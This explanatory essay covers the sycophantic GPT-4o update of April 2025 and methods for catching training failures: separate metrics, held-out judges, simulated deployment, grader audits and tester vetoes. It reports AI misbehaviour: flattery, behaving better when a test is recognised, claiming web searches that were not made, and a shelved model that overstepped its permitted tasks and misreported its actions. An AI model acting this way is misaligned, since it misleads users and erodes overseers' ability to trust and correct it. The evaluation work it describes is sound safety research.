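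Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the resignation letter example, this could happen if the old reward scored the letter with a calculation (B) 0.20 above the glowing letter (A), and each of three changes moved the gap 0.08 in A's favour. Any one change would leave B ahead by 0.12, but all three would put A ahead by 0.04.

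The finished model scored well on most offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

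OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call". Under its new rule, concerns about deception, personality or other behaviour can block a launch, even if they rest only on people's impressions and the A/B tests look good.

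*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

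OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published no evidence for it, such as weights, test scores or a comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs signal. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The later account calls them an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either account. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which fits the explanation but comes from the same internal inquiry. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted three months later that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification.

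### Separate numbers and a held-out judge

A company should start by reporting every goal separately, because a combined score can rise while one goal gets worse. Averages over all messages can also hide a failure. If 2% of messages ask for advice on a major personal decision, and the safety score on those falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the average safety score falls by only 0.008. The company therefore needs separate figures for the kinds of message where harm is likely.

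*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI can get such figures from ordinary conversations. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then estimate a separate rate for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

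Williams and colleagues compared this simulation method with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

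The simulated conversations were also harder for GPT-5.2 to recognise as tests. This matters because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass conventional evaluations and still behave badly with users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it said yes for about 99% or more of those from conventional evaluations, but for only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones.

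Next, the company should use a held-out judge, meaning a person or model whose scores weren't used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out judge's ratings stall or fall, that is a sign of failure. OpenAI's A/B test was a poor held-out judge for the April update because it counted thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded, and users' preferences. A flattering model was likely to do well on both.

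A judge also stops being held out once the company uses it to choose between models. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI picked HH from a handful of candidates because it stood out in the A/B test. That amounts to best-of-n sampling over whole models instead of replies, with user approval as the score. A company that chooses a model this way needs a second judge for the final check.

### Reading the outputs that gained most

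A good judge's scores can show that something is wrong without showing what it is. To find out, the company can run the same prompts through the old and new models, sort the replies by how much the training score rose, and read those at the top. If training has gone well, these replies will have improved for different reasons, but if it has gone badly, the same trick will keep appearing, such as a stock warning, a compliment or the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned.

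OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Researchers compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

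Training applied that reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. A company therefore can't assume that a signal affects only the messages it was designed for, and should also read outputs from unrelated tasks early on. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, but had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause, and that model used the words even more.

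### Borderline cases

Replies to borderline cases may drift even if replies to clear ones stay the same. OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests in April 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company also tested high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. A request for a resignation letter belongs to neither group. The company should keep a set of borderline messages, have several people judge the old and new replies to each, and record the spread of their answers. Some disagreement is normal, but a shift in one direction is a sign of failure, for instance if most judges find that the new replies take the user's side more often.

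Comparing replies to pairs of messages can make the test sharper, and it doesn't require a definition of harm. According to Georgetown Law, the Model Spec requires that the facts in a reply to an objective question not depend on how the user phrases it. The company could send the resignation request twice, once from an excited user and once from a worried one, with the same savings and income. If only the worried user learns how long her savings will last, the assistant is adjusting the facts to the user's mood.

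Some tests should be long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long exchanges. A psychiatrist who tested GPT-5 told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it handled individual crises well but missed harmful patterns that built up over many messages.

### Several amounts of training, and every new signal

The company should run all these checks on several copies of the model saved during training, which it needs anyway to choose a stopping point. A fault that grows steadily from one copy to the next probably comes from training, while one that is equally common in every copy was probably there at the start. Varying the weight on one signal similarly helps show whether that signal contributes to a fault, as Meta found with Love reactions.

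The trained system should be compared with an old version as well as more recent ones. If each of five updates makes the assistant slightly more flattering, every comparison with the previous version may look acceptable even though the total change is large. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted after the April launch that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so a comparison with the March version alone would have understated the problem.

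Whenever the company adds a reward signal, it should repeat the checks on the complete system, including checks for goals unrelated to the new signal. It should look for the failure OpenAI suspects happened in April, when each change passed alone but the combination failed. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models. Engineers could instead train four models, one with all three changes and three that each leave out one change. If flattery drops sharply without the thumbs signal, they have much better evidence of the cause than OpenAI published.

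### When a perfect grader fails its audit

The graders need checking too, but one natural way to check them becomes misleading as the policy improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks where success requires two conditions, F and M. For the resignation letter, F might be "safe" and M "useful". To audit its grader for F, the company collects fresh replies from the current policy and labels each one as an overall success or failure. It then calculates the AUC, the probability that the grader scores a random success higher than a random failure, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

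Let q be the share of failures that satisfy F and fail only M. Then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC when the failures are replies that break F, which are the ones this grader is supposed to catch. A_cross is the AUC when the failures satisfy F. A perfect grader for F has an A_own of 1. It gives every reply that satisfies F the same score, so A_cross is 0.5, and the formula becomes

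AUC = 1 − q/2

Suppose 600 of the assistant's replies are failures. Before training, 300 of them are unsafe, so q is 0.5 and a perfect safety grader has an AUC of 0.75. After training, only 18 are unsafe and the other 582 are safe but useless, so q is 0.97 and the AUC is 0.515. The grader is still perfect, but its AUC has fallen almost to chance because training removed most of the unsafe replies.

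At this point we can't tell from the audit how well the grader does its job. A grader that ranks every unsafe reply above every success would also have an AUC of 0.515 if its A_cross were 0.53. In general, A_own can take any value when q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed the same fall with learned graders. In an engine-design task, where F was whether a design was feasible, training raised the success rate from 2.6% to 9.5%, and the feasibility grader's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. On school-level maths problems, where F was whether the answer was in the required box, success rose from 30% to 65% and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The grader still separated successes from unboxed answers almost perfectly (A_own = 0.995).

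The audit can even rank the worse of two graders higher. One learned grader for the engines had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519. With q at 0.97, its AUC is 0.532, higher than the perfect grader's 0.515, because its scores contain a little information about M, which it isn't meant to measure.

The damage comes when a company retrains the grader because of the low AUC. The researchers tested this on programs for processing heart signals, where F meant running within time and memory limits. They used two types of grader on outputs from two language models, for four settings in total. All four graders still judged F perfectly on the original models' outputs, but a rule to retrain whenever the AUC fell by 0.05 would have led to retraining every one.

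| How they retrained the grader | AUC for F on the original models' outputs |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.00 in all four settings |
| New outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.52 to 0.91 |
| New outputs, labelled by F | 0.77 in one setting, at least 0.99 in the others |
| The same, plus as many of the original model's outputs | 1.00 in all four settings |

When the graders were retrained on overall success, a system that picked the best of 16 programs broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often and picked successful programs 2 to 6 points less often. Correct labels for F prevented most of the harm, but not all, because the improved policies produced few failures of F for a grader to learn from. Adding outputs from before training restored those examples.

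A similar repair helped on a set of online comments labelled for emotion. A grader trained with only eight failures from the condition it graded had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised this to 0.550, and adding 80 failures of the right kind instead raised it to 0.606. The researchers chose this pair of emotions after looking at the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the heart-signal test, for which they registered their predictions in advance.

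The company should therefore test a safety grader against safety labels, on a set with many unsafe replies. When q is 0.97, finding 30 unsafe replies means labelling about 1,000 failures from the current policy, so saving unsafe replies from earlier versions takes less work. Reusing older replies also fits the earlier finding that reward models did best when researchers retrained them on all the comparisons collected so far.

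The graders in these experiments were small, and Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain one based on a large language model. They don't claim that any company runs exactly this cycle of audit and retraining. One of their six predictions failed, because retraining didn't reliably raise even the AUC that had prompted it. Their repair requires trustworthy labels for F, which borderline replies don't have. A company with a vague goal can still audit its grader on clearly safe and clearly unsafe replies, and report the borderline ones separately.

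### Who decides when numbers and judgement disagree

After these checks, the numbers may look good while experienced testers still feel uneasy. A company could treat their unease as one more input, or give them a veto.

The April episode is the best-known argument for a veto, since the testers were right to disagree with the metrics. People who know a system well can notice a fault that nobody has built a test for. The goblins are a smaller example. OpenAI first counted them after a safety researcher came across a few and asked colleagues to include them in a check.

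A veto can be worthwhile even if most objections are mistaken. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 60% of harmful updates and 20% of good ones. Only a quarter of their objections concern a harmful update. Blocking every update they object to is still the better policy if releasing a harmful one does more than three times as much harm as holding back a good one. That may well be the case when hundreds of millions of people use the product.

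But one case doesn't establish how often testers are right. Companies have no reason to publicise launches that testers disliked and users enjoyed, so nobody outside knows the rate of false alarms. Testers can also be inconsistent, because "slightly off" is too vague to apply the same way twice. Some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. A company could ask testers to write down before each launch what they expect to go wrong, then compare their predictions with what happened, as Williams and colleagues do with their forecasts. It could then turn confirmed objections into tests, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

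People also can't read enough conversations to find rare harms. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a team that holds 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A human veto over each launch is manageable because there are few launches, but it has to be combined with automatic checks on far larger samples. Even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million.

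Commercial pressure is probably the most serious problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a personality they were attached to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users and, in October, promised a version that behaved more like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that same month that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. These events don't prove that anyone overruled a safety objection, but they show the pressure a tester with a veto would face, especially if her own manager has to meet the target.

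In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that those gains didn't make up for its failures to stay within its authority and to tell users clearly what it had done. OpenAI in effect treated these two goals as constraints. The decision is evidence that a company under pressure will sometimes hold back a product. It doesn't test the April rule, because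 the worrying signs came from the company's tests and not from a tester's unease about a model that had passed them.

A veto is safer if testers can use it to block a model that passes every test but not to approve one that fails. Pressure on them could then at worst remove an extra safeguard. Who holds the veto also matters. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the April update and what score it had needed to reach, and OpenAI's account includes neither answer. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the Astra decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

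Outside reviewers would need their own evidence, and public conversations can provide some. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts of misbehaviour rates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. That is accurate enough to help outside reviewers decide where to look more closely, but not to justify blocking a launch by itself.
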